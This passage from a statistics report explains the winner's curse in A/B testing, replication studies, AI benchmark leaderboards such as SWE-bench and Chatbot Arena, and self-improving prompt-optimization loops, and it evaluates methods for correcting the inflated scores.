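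The planning problem described earlier also arose in genetics. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, Garner attributed geneticists' failures to replicate findings to the inflated estimates they had used to choose the size of follow-up studies.

### What happens when companies repeat their product tests

In an A/B test, an internet company shows a product change to a random group of users and compares them with users who see the old version. Companies typically launch the changes that show a statistically significant gain. Microsoft now runs about 100,000 such tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). Measured gains are usually under 1% and rarely over 2 or 3%.

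Deng and colleagues used 1,026 experiments by one Microsoft product team to observe the winner's curse directly. They split the users of each experiment at random into two halves, as if the team had run it twice, and selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in the first half. If no change had made any difference, about 103 would have met that threshold. Small effects shrank to almost nothing in the second half, while large ones kept most of their size. Effects shrank more in experiments with fewer than 20 million users.

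Very small tests can greatly exaggerate effects. A 2023 article in a marketing journal reported that rounding the corners of web buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with roughly 2 to 3 million users each. The gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

With 919 visits, a test could reach significance only if it showed a gain of about 50% or more. Kohavi and colleagues picked this study because its result looked implausible, so we can't use it to estimate how much significant results usually overstate the true gain.

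### Adding up the gains of launched features

Companies also add up the measured gains of everything a team has launched, for example to set the team's budget. The winner's curse inflates this total. Lee and Shen developed a correction for the total while working on experiments at Airbnb, and they describe it in *Winner's Curse* (2018).

Suppose a change has true value t, its measurement has noise e, and the company launches it if the measured gain exceeds k. Averaged over all outcomes, including those where the company doesn't launch it, the change adds a bias of

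e × φ((k − t)/e)

to the total, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This is the chance of a launch multiplied by the average overstatement when one happens. Because t is unknown, the correction uses the measured gain in its place. The company adds up the result over all the changes it tested, including the failures, and subtracts the sum from the total. As Deng and colleagues point out, this corrects the total but not the estimate for any single feature.

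The correction is rough because it uses a noisy measurement in place of the true value. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that do nothing and launches those that measure at least 1.96e. On average, the launched changes will appear to gain 5.8e in total, but the correction will subtract 10.8e, so the team will appear to have done harm. If every change instead has a true value of 1.96e, the total is too high by 40e and the correction removes only 28e. A reader doubted the method's effectiveness, and Gelman replied in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* by recommending a multilevel model, which shrinks each estimate according to its noise.

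A company can also check the total gain from its launches by keeping some users on the old version throughout and comparing them with users who received every launch. This new estimate can be smaller than the sum of the gains estimated in the separate experiments even without the winner's curse, because two features that solve the same problem may together gain little more than either alone.

Kohavi and colleagues report that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results raised the share of visitors who book by 6% in total, with an average gain of 0.3% per successful experiment, which implies about 20 successes. If all 250 changes had been useless, about six would still have passed the usual significance test as gains, so luck might account for part of such a total.

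### How heavy the tail is at Bing

Earlier calculations showed that the right correction for an outstanding result depends mostly on how common outstanding true values are. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) measured how common they are for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*. A 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, describes 1,466 experiments with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The measured changes had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest gain was 1.525%, or 24 standard deviations.

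To separate true values from noise, the researchers assumed that true values follow a Student-t distribution and fitted it to the data, given each experiment's known noise. The estimated tail index was 1.15 for the main measure and between 0.84 and 1.32 for three other short-term measures. Tails this heavy, with an index below 2, give the distribution infinite variance, and a few huge successes can outweigh everything else. *A/B Testing* also estimates that the average idea is slightly harmful, so launching everything would have made Bing worse.

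*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), an overview by four of the same researchers, shows how this affects shrinkage in a typical Bing experiment, using a tail index of 1.31 and noise of 0.0224%. The table compares these estimates with those from a normal distribution with about the same mean and variance as the Bing data.

| Measured gain | Standard errors from zero | Estimate with heavy tails | Estimate with a normal distribution |
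|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.500% | 22 | 0.498% | 0.198% |

The second result would count as statistically significant, but about 80% of it is probably luck. The share due to luck falls to about 40% at 3.61 standard errors and is negligible at 22. Under the normal distribution, luck accounts for roughly 60% of the gain in all three cases.

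The tail estimate depends on a few extreme experiments, and faulty outliers among them can make a light tail look heavy. The researchers therefore removed experiments with any sign of technical problems, but some faults could have gone undetected. Kohavi and colleagues describe a faulty test at the Wikimedia Foundation in which rounding the corners of a donation box seemed to lower the result by 15%. The staff found this implausible, and an outside statistician traced it to a bug in how the system assigned users or recorded the data.

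### Many small experiments or a few large ones

A company with a fixed number of users can test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. A small experiment can reveal only large effects. If large effects almost never occur, a small experiment will hardly ever change the company's decision, so it is nearly worthless. If the distribution of effects has a heavy enough tail, large effects provide most of the total benefit, and small experiments are enough to find them. Azevedo and colleagues prove that a few large experiments are better when the tail index is above 3, and many small ones are better when it is below 3, where the tail is heavier.

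For Bing's main measure, they calculate that an experiment with 1 million users would provide 75% of the benefit of one with 20 million. In the 2018 draft, testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users raises the overall gain by 18.5%. In a later version, quoted in the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the increase is 17%, and the best 2% of ideas account for 74.8% of Bing's past gains.

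The calculation assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the current ones. Some evidence supports this. In some parts of Bing, about 20% of ideas fail a preliminary screening, and that screening seems to predict ideas' actual results poorly.

With normally distributed true values, testing each candidate longer was a better use of data than testing more candidates. The Bing results favor the opposite, running more experiments with fewer users in each. But cutting an experiment from 20 million users to 1 million makes the noise about 4.5 times as large, so a measured gain of a given size needs more shrinkage. A company that runs many small experiments still needs a larger second test to find out how good its winners are.

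The advice also depends on what the company measures. Bing's engineers consider two measures of long-term use more important, and the estimated tail indices for these were 3.8 and 4.0. These values favour large experiments, but the tails are difficult to estimate because the measures are noisy and hard to change. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing results to newer products or other settings.

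### Replication in psychology and social science

The latest large replication project covers 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published from 2009 to 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Twelve other definitions of success gave rates from 29% to 75%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

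The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But a study large enough to have that chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. If every true correlation were 0.10, more than half of such replications would fail even though the effects were real.

The significance threshold alone could produce a fall of this size. In studies with about 100 participants, a true correlation of 0.10 has roughly a one in six chance of being significantly positive, and the correlations that reach significance average 0.25. But about five in six tests would then miss significance, whereas Tyner and colleagues found that 90% of the 3,066 results in a sample of 200 published papers were significant. So if the threshold explains most of the fall, researchers must have left out a great many unsuccessful tests.

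Flexible analysis is another explanation for the fall from 0.25 to 0.10. A researcher can exclude some participants, try several outcome measures and report the combination that gives the best result, which is also a way of selecting from many noisy results. People in the replication may differ from those in the original study, which could change the true effect. Because the fall combines several problems, it is not an estimate of the winner's curse alone.

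### What carries over to AI research

AI researchers can also judge a result by its size relative to its standard error. In the earlier comparison of two systems that disagree on 10% of 600 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.3 percentage points. The genetic threshold of 5.45 standard errors would require a gain of 7 points, which is too strict for most AI comparisons because it allows for a million tests. For a team that tried 100 versions, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors, or 4.5 points. A measured gain just above that threshold would still probably be larger than the true gain.

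A lab that keeps its records could also use a method Coey and Cunningham proposed for A/B tests. It would randomly split the test questions in half, score every candidate on both halves, and fit a curve that predicts the second score from the first. The curve shows how much a given score tends to fall on retesting, without any assumption about the distribution of true values. The lab has to include the losing candidates and account for the full test being less noisy than either half. If each candidate comes from a single training run, the method will not account for luck in training.

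Bing's tail index describes small changes to a mature search engine. It does not carry over to new training methods or AI-written programs, because nothing suggests that their effects have the same distribution. The genetic corrections are also hard to apply to published AI results. Geneticists can list every variant they tested and can't adjust a variant to make it score better, whereas AI researchers can keep changing a method until it does well on a benchmark, and often publish only the final version. In this respect, AI papers are closer to those in social science.

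Anyone who uses top scores to track frontier capability also needs to decide whether to estimate the true value of the selected candidate or that of the best candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the two. If two models' true values differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the winning score is on average 0.44 standard deviations above the winner's true value and 0.20 above the better model's.

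## Audits of public AI leaderboards

Unlike most research papers, a public leaderboard lists the losing entries as well as the winner. If it also publishes every entry's result on every task, anyone can estimate how much of the top score is luck. Xu and colleagues did this for 14 benchmarks. Their method can't detect luck from versions that developers tested privately and dropped. Such private testing is the subject of a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes.

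### How the bootstrap estimates the overstatement

Observing the winner's curse directly would require running the same contest many times with new tasks. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, simulates this by drawing tasks at random from those already in the benchmark. Xu and colleagues applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 real software issues and 173 entries, each a language model combined with the agent software that runs it.

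1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing the same task to come up more than once. Keep all 173 results for each task drawn.
2. Score and rank all the entries again on these 268 tasks.
3. Take the new leader and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73.

For a benchmark with N tasks and draws of m tasks, the estimated overstatement is

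√(m/N) × average of (new leader's score on the drawn tasks − its score on all tasks)

In each repetition, the drawn tasks serve as the benchmark and scores on the full set serve as the true scores, so the difference in step 3 is the part of the new leader's score that is due to luck. Keeping all the results for a task together preserves the noise that entries share because they attempt the same tasks.

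Drawing all 500 tasks would make the estimate too low. Suppose two entries are equally good, but one scored 2 points higher because the tasks happened to suit it. The bootstrap treats this gap as real, so the lucky entry wins too many of the repetitions. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise larger relative to the gap, so equally good entries swap ranks more often. It also enlarges the differences in step 3, but because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, step 4 can scale them back to the full benchmark.

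But draws that are too small also hide real differences. Xu and colleagues simulated two models on 500 tasks. When the models' true values were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average, and the bootstrap correction removed all but 0.22 points. When the better model's true value was 60%, it nearly always won and its score was overstated by less than 0.01 points, but the correction still subtracted 0.18 points. With much smaller draws, the correction subtracted 0.82 points.

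Researchers call the best score so far on a benchmark the state of the art, and often take it as an estimate of what the best existing method can do. In the closer of these two contests, the winning score averaged 51.51%, which is 1.01 points above the better model's true value of 50.5%. The best model's true value can be estimated without knowing which model is best, but the bootstrap correction estimates the true value of the model that won.

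### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves. They ranked the entries on one half, applied the correction, and checked the leader's score on the other half, repeating this 200 times for each benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the leader's uncorrected score fell by an average of 2.38 points on the second half, and the correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points. Half a benchmark is noisier than the full one, so these falls are larger than the overstatement on the real leaderboards.

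The accuracy of the correction varied between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks, the leader's score fell by 7.83 points, and the correction accounted for 4.61 of those points. On the airline part of Tau2-Bench, a customer service test with 50 tasks, the correction was 1.59 points too large. All 200 splits of a benchmark reuse the same tasks, so the average over the 14 benchmarks is better evidence than the result for any one of them.

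The second test compared the method with three alternatives on 100 simulated leaderboards, which were modelled on SWE-bench Verified and had known true values.

| Correction | Average overstatement left | Typical error of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Bootstrap with all tasks | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
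| Repeated splitting into halves | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes removed little of the bias, probably because it estimated one prior from all 173 entries. Their true values vary so widely that the reliability of the scores is high, so the method hardly shrinks any of them. Near the top, the entries are close together and luck matters much more. An analyst shrinking a record score should therefore compare it with its close rivals instead of the whole list.

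No method reduced the typical error below 1.55 points, because correcting the average bias leaves the rest of the noise in place.

### Corrections on 14 benchmarks

The audit covers five families of benchmarks. SWE-bench tests programming, and Tau2-Bench tests customer service. LiveBench has separate parts for coding, language and instruction following. In AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, an AI judge scores the answers. The last column of the table counts the entries in the leading tier, a group whose order the benchmark can't determine. Xu and colleagues identified this tier by taking the range of ranks that each entry occupied in the middle 80% of the repetitions and grouping entries whose ranges all share at least one rank.

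| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Correction (points) | Leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.20 | 5 |
| LiveBench language | 140 | 81 | 69.8 | 1.90 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| LiveBench coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7 | 1.11 | 2 |
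| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.8 | 1.09 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 0.87 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5 | 0.63 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Tau2 telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, all three parts | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 0.12 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

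The correction exceeds 1 point on 7 of the 14 benchmarks, and 12 have more than one entry in the leading tier. The number of entries matters less than the number of tasks and how close the top scores are. The correction is only 0.53 points on AlpacaEval 2, which has 208 entries, but 3.07 points on the airline test, which has seven. The retail and telecom tests have the same number of tasks and entries, but the telecom test has a clear leader with a nearly perfect score, so luck can have little effect on the result.

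These figures depend on treating the tasks as independent. The telecom tasks cover only three types of problem. If results on tasks of the same type are correlated, the correction for that benchmark increases from 0.18 to 1.05 points, although three types are too few for a precise estimate. For SWE-bench Verified, allowing for correlation among issues from the same software project hardly changes the correction.

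The correction also depends on how many tasks are drawn. Xu and colleagues chose their default number before looking at the results, and it gave the smallest correction of the six sizes they tried on every benchmark. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the estimated correction ranges from 1.12 points at the default to 1.91 with much smaller draws. The 0.90 in the table is lower because two entries tied for first, and the audit assigns each the average of the first-place and second-place corrections.

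### SWE-bench Verified and its record scores

The audit used the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of February 27, 2026. The top two entries both scored 79.2%, or 78.3% after the correction, and both used Claude 4.5 Opus, with different agent software. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the bootstrap repetitions. The third entry, which used Doubao-Seed-Code and scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. The leading tier has 13 entries if the ranges cover 80% of the repetitions, and 29 if they cover 99%.

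A simple calculation would give a far larger overstatement. The noise in a score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and κ(173) is about 2.7. If all 173 entries were equally good and their noise independent, the winner's score would be about 4.9 points too high.

But most of the 173 entries are too weak to win. With 13 equally good contenders, the overstatement falls to 3.0 points. The contenders also attempt the same tasks, so they share some of their noise. By a rough calculation from the simulation's settings, the shared part is slightly less than half of the noise variance among the top entries, which lowers the overstatement to about 2.2 points. The shared part could be larger on the real leaderboard, where several entries use the same language model. The 13 are also not all equally good, which reduces the overstatement further.

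The bootstrap may also subtract slightly too little. In the simulation it removed 1.20 points on average when the overstatement was 1.41. Given this and the larger estimates from smaller draws, the first-place score is plausibly overstated by 1 to 2 points.

During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated amount by which the current leaders' scores are too high. A single increase that small is weak evidence that the new entry is better than the one it replaced.

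But we shouldn't subtract 0.9 points from every increase, because the previous record also contained luck. Scores on 500 tasks change in steps of 0.2 points, so 13 increases of the reported sizes must add up to at least 8 points. On average, luck can't have contributed more to the year's rise than the overstatement of the final record, which is probably 1 or 2 points. Most of the rise therefore reflects better performance on these tasks, even though many of the individual records could be luck.

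A larger benchmark would make individual records more informative, but the number of tasks needed rises quickly. Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the error in a record score to 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified would take around 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to 0.1 points around 63,000.

The audit also covers only the submitted entries. A team might run ten equally good versions of its agent on the 500 tasks and submit only the best. If each pair of versions disagrees on 10% of the tasks, each version's score has about 1 point of independent noise, and the best of the ten will score 1.5 points too high on average. The bootstrap can't correct for this because the other nine versions are not on the leaderboard.

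### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 17 points should beat it 52% of the time, and one that leads by 100 points should win 64% of the time.

In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published a policy that limits the public leaderboard to models that outsiders can use. Developers could also test unreleased models under anonymous names, and the public never saw the scores of versions that were never released.

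Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how much developers used this option. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They collected contests covering about 5,800 votes between January and March 2025 and identified the models' developers from the models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including its tests on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

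LMArena denied favouring large companies. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it wrote that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

Singh and colleagues also simulated how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. The May 2025 version of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, contains two conflicting results. The gain is about 100 points with 10 variants in a summary of the findings, but about 50 points with 20 variants in the main text. By the formula for the best of n, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second, so the two results can't describe the same simulation. The abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and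 their slides for the conference give no figure for the gain. Neither result is therefore a reliable estimate of it.

LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen how far apart the simulated variants were, and that the size of the gain depended entirely on this choice. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, choosing the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each raised the score by about 11 points. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed up real differences between variants with luck in the votes.

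### Two identical models with different scores

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary statistical noise. The intervals extend about 21 points on either side, so if they are 95% intervals, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The scores of two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time.

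Ordinary noise causes the winner's curse, so it can occur even when the scores' intervals overlap. A developer who enters two identical models and publishes the higher score will overstate the true value by about 6 points on average. This is less than the full 17-point gap between the scores because the higher score was probably too high and the lower one too low.

A second experiment compared two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere's internal tests had rated the two about equally, but on Arena they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. This 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, which suggests that Arena's voters did prefer the higher-scoring version. The experiment can't show how much of the gap was real.

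### Better variants and lucky variants

The two sides' figures measure different things. A developer who tests 27 variants may find one that voters really prefer, or one that got lucky votes. The formulas for the best of n candidates separate real preference from luck. LMArena's figure of an 11-point gain from picking the best of 50 identical variants implies noise of about 5 points in each score after 3,000 votes. The table uses this noise level to show the average result when a developer picks the best of 27 variants.

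| Standard deviation of true values | Lead of the best over the average variant | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 51 | 49 | 2 |

With this many votes, a 50-point gain from private testing must come almost entirely from real differences between the variants. If the variants are equally good, luck alone produces a gain of only about 10 points. The overstatement is larger with fewer votes. At 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, it would be about 17 points for 27 equally good variants, though Arena typically collects more votes.

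LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is right for someone choosing a model to use, because the better variant is the one on offer, but it is less helpful for judging which company has the better training methods. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with a weaker family of models overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival entered only one. The published model could be better than the rival's even though the method that produced it was worse on average.

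A real gain on Arena may also not extend to other uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. Fresh votes from the same kind of visitor would not reveal this sort of tuning to a benchmark.

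LMArena points out that Arena keeps collecting votes after a developer chooses its best-scoring variant, so the bias from that choice eventually disappears. How quickly it does so depends on whether the score still includes the votes used to choose the variant. If it does, an overstatement of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000. If the score uses only votes cast after the choice, the bias disappears immediately, as in any held-out replication.

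### Changes to Arena's rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

The operators adopted neither recommendation. In their reply, they said they planned instead to label a new model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes.

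The April 30, 2026, policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applies a similar label more widely. Any model that developers tested anonymously before its release now has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough fresh votes, however many variants they tested. The policy doesn't specify the number of votes. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing, but they can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

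The policy also requires a developer who wants an early score on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one the public receives. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

Separately, Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, calculated from the confidence intervals of all the listed scores. Readers can see from the ranges when the order of two models is uncertain, but the ranges don't account for selection among unlisted variants. To estimate how much that selection inflates a score, readers would need to know how many variants the developer tested, which the policy doesn't require anyone to publish.

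## Experiments on AI systems that select their own improvements

When an AI system improves itself by trial and error, researchers can record every version it tries, whereas outsiders can rarely count the versions a developer tried before entering a leaderboard. Researchers can also score the winning version on data not used to choose it, which shows how much of the system's reported progress is luck.

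An AI system that selects its own improvements works in a loop. It proposes changes to a prompt, a program or a training recipe and scores each new version on a selection set, the questions it uses for choosing. If the best new version beats the current one, it becomes the starting point for the next round. Language models need little compute to write new versions, so the number of candidates rises quickly. Four proposals per round make 80 candidates after 20 rounds. Scoring 80 candidates on a long test takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to keep the selection set small. But with only 16 questions, one lucky answer adds more than 6 percentage points to a score.

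### How much a loop overstates its own progress

Hu and Tang had small open-weight Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model received its current instructions and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. The loop kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

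Hu and Tang held out 600 questions per task, enough to measure the real effect of a change with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. In their exploratory runs, the wrong answers shown to the model came from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model more information and also improved the measurement. For the main study, they took these examples from a separate pool, held out 600 new questions per task, and fixed five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They finished the analysis program ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of the 336 were complete, which they list as a deviation from the plan. They later found that 12 held-out TREC questions had the same wording as questions outside the held-out set, but removing them did not change the main conclusions.

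The table shows averages over eight runs per setting, in percentage points. The overstatement is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting sentence.

| Task and model size | Overstatement with 16 questions | With 64 | With 256 | Real gain with 16 questions | With 64 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
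| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77.

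Increasing the number of questions from 16 to 256 cuts the noise to a quarter. By the earlier formula for normally distributed values, this should divide the overstatement by four if the candidates are equally good, and by up to sixteen if their true quality differs a lot. The overstatement fell by a factor of about 4 on GSM8K, 5 on Banking77 and 12 to 13 on TREC. These results fit the predicted range, although the formula assumes fresh questions and these loops used the same ones in every round.

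A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but had no clear benefit on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points in the main study, while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The exploratory runs had shown a larger loss there, 5.4 points over three runs, and one of the five hypotheses was that this loss would recur. Neither loss was significant.

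In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every proposal on the held-out questions, including the rejected ones. On TREC, at least three-quarters of the first rewrites improved on the starting sentence. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite made the instruction worse in every setting. Stronger models wrote only slightly better proposals. The loop therefore mostly chose among harmful changes, where a good score is especially likely to be luck. When Hu and Tang picked the best of four rewrites using 16 questions, its real lead over the other rewrites was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

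They also tested whether theory could predict the overstatement of individual changes, using estimates of the typical quality of proposals from the earlier runs. The prediction should hold only for changes accepted in the first round, before the loop has reused any questions. With 16 questions, these changes were overstated by an average of 9.1 points, against a prediction of 9.0. With 64 questions, the average was 3.2 and the prediction was 3.8. The predictions were much less accurate for single settings. The small model's overstatement was 1.9 points on TREC, against a prediction of 5.9, and 12.9 on Banking77, against a prediction of 7.0. Each of these comparisons includes only four to six accepted changes.

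### Why a lucky version is hard to displace

Most self-improving systems use the same selection set in every round, so if luck raised the current version's score, every new version has to beat that inflated score. The same problem arises when a baseline was selected for its high score in an earlier comparison.

Suppose the current instruction gets 60% of all such questions right but got 12 of the 16 in the selection set right, or 75%. A challenger that gets 65% of all such questions right is better, but it needs at least 13 correct answers on the set to replace the current instruction. If luck affects the two scores independently, this will happen only 13% of the time. If both answered 16 fresh questions, the challenger would win slightly more than half the time.

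Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Lock-in also blocks bad changes. In the same example, a challenger that gets 55% right would win about 32% of the time on fresh questions, but only 3% of the time against the lucky score. When most proposals are harmful, this protection can be worth more than the improvements that lock-in blocks. The effect is also weaker if the challenger is a light rewrite of the current instruction, because it will answer many questions the same way and share some of its luck.

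The evidence for lock-in is suggestive. With 16 questions, changes that replaced an already selected instruction were overstated by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh questions. In the runs where the researchers scored every proposal, the share that seemed to be improvements fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the second half of the run, but only from 50% to 16% on the held-out questions. However, most of the late improvements on the held-out questions were smaller than the standard error of that measurement, so there may have been few real improvements to miss.

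In one exploratory test, the loop drew a new selection set of 64 questions in every round. Over three runs it accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when the questions stayed the same, and a larger share of them were harmful. The final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs of one task are too few for a general conclusion.

Lock-in reduces the overstatement of each later change, but the total overstatement keeps growing. In the main study with 16 questions, the total averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the second half of the run, after subtracting any luck in the starting sentence's score.

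### Stricter rules for accepting changes

An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with the simple one of accepting anything that scores higher:

- A significance test accepts the best candidate only if its advantage would be unlikely to arise by chance.
- Select-then-confirm chooses the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
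- A Bayesian rule shrinks each measured gain, using what earlier runs showed about typical proposals, and accepts the best candidate if its shrunken gain is still positive.

None of these methods led to better instructions over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below the simple rule on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could also be due to chance. The significance test lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

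The significance test did badly because 16 questions rarely provide enough evidence. To pass at the 5% level, a new instruction has to correct at least five wrong answers without making any right answers wrong, an apparent gain of 31 percentage points. Over eight TREC runs with the smaller model, the test accepted two changes, while the simple rule accepted 22. The test blocked the four harmful changes among those 22, but it also blocked most of the good ones.

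The Bayesian rule worked for isolated decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, it raised real accuracy by an average of 0.28 points per decision, while the simple rule lowered it by 0.47. The Bayesian rule did better mainly because it accepted only 8% of changes, compared with 44% for the simple rule. This advantage disappeared in whole runs on reused questions, perhaps because the current version's lucky score already acted as a threshold.

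### What two prompt optimizers report

Hu and Tang also tested two ready-made prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with a newer Qwen model. GEPA uses a language model to rewrite the instruction based on failed answers, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions, then searches among them. The table compares the gain in validation score with the real gain on the 600 held-out questions, averaged over five runs.

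| Optimizer and task | Reported gain with 16 questions | Real gain | Reported gain with 256 questions | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, GEPA's validation scores showed twice the real gain on TREC and about fifteen times the real gain on Banking77. GEPA uses these scores internally. Its developers reported results on separate test sets, so their published gains are not inflated in this way.

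Chance errors in the scores of both the starting and final versions can exaggerate a reported gain. On TREC, the final version's validation score was 14.1 points above its held-out accuracy. The other 5.5 points of exaggeration arose because the starting version happened to score too low on the 16 questions.

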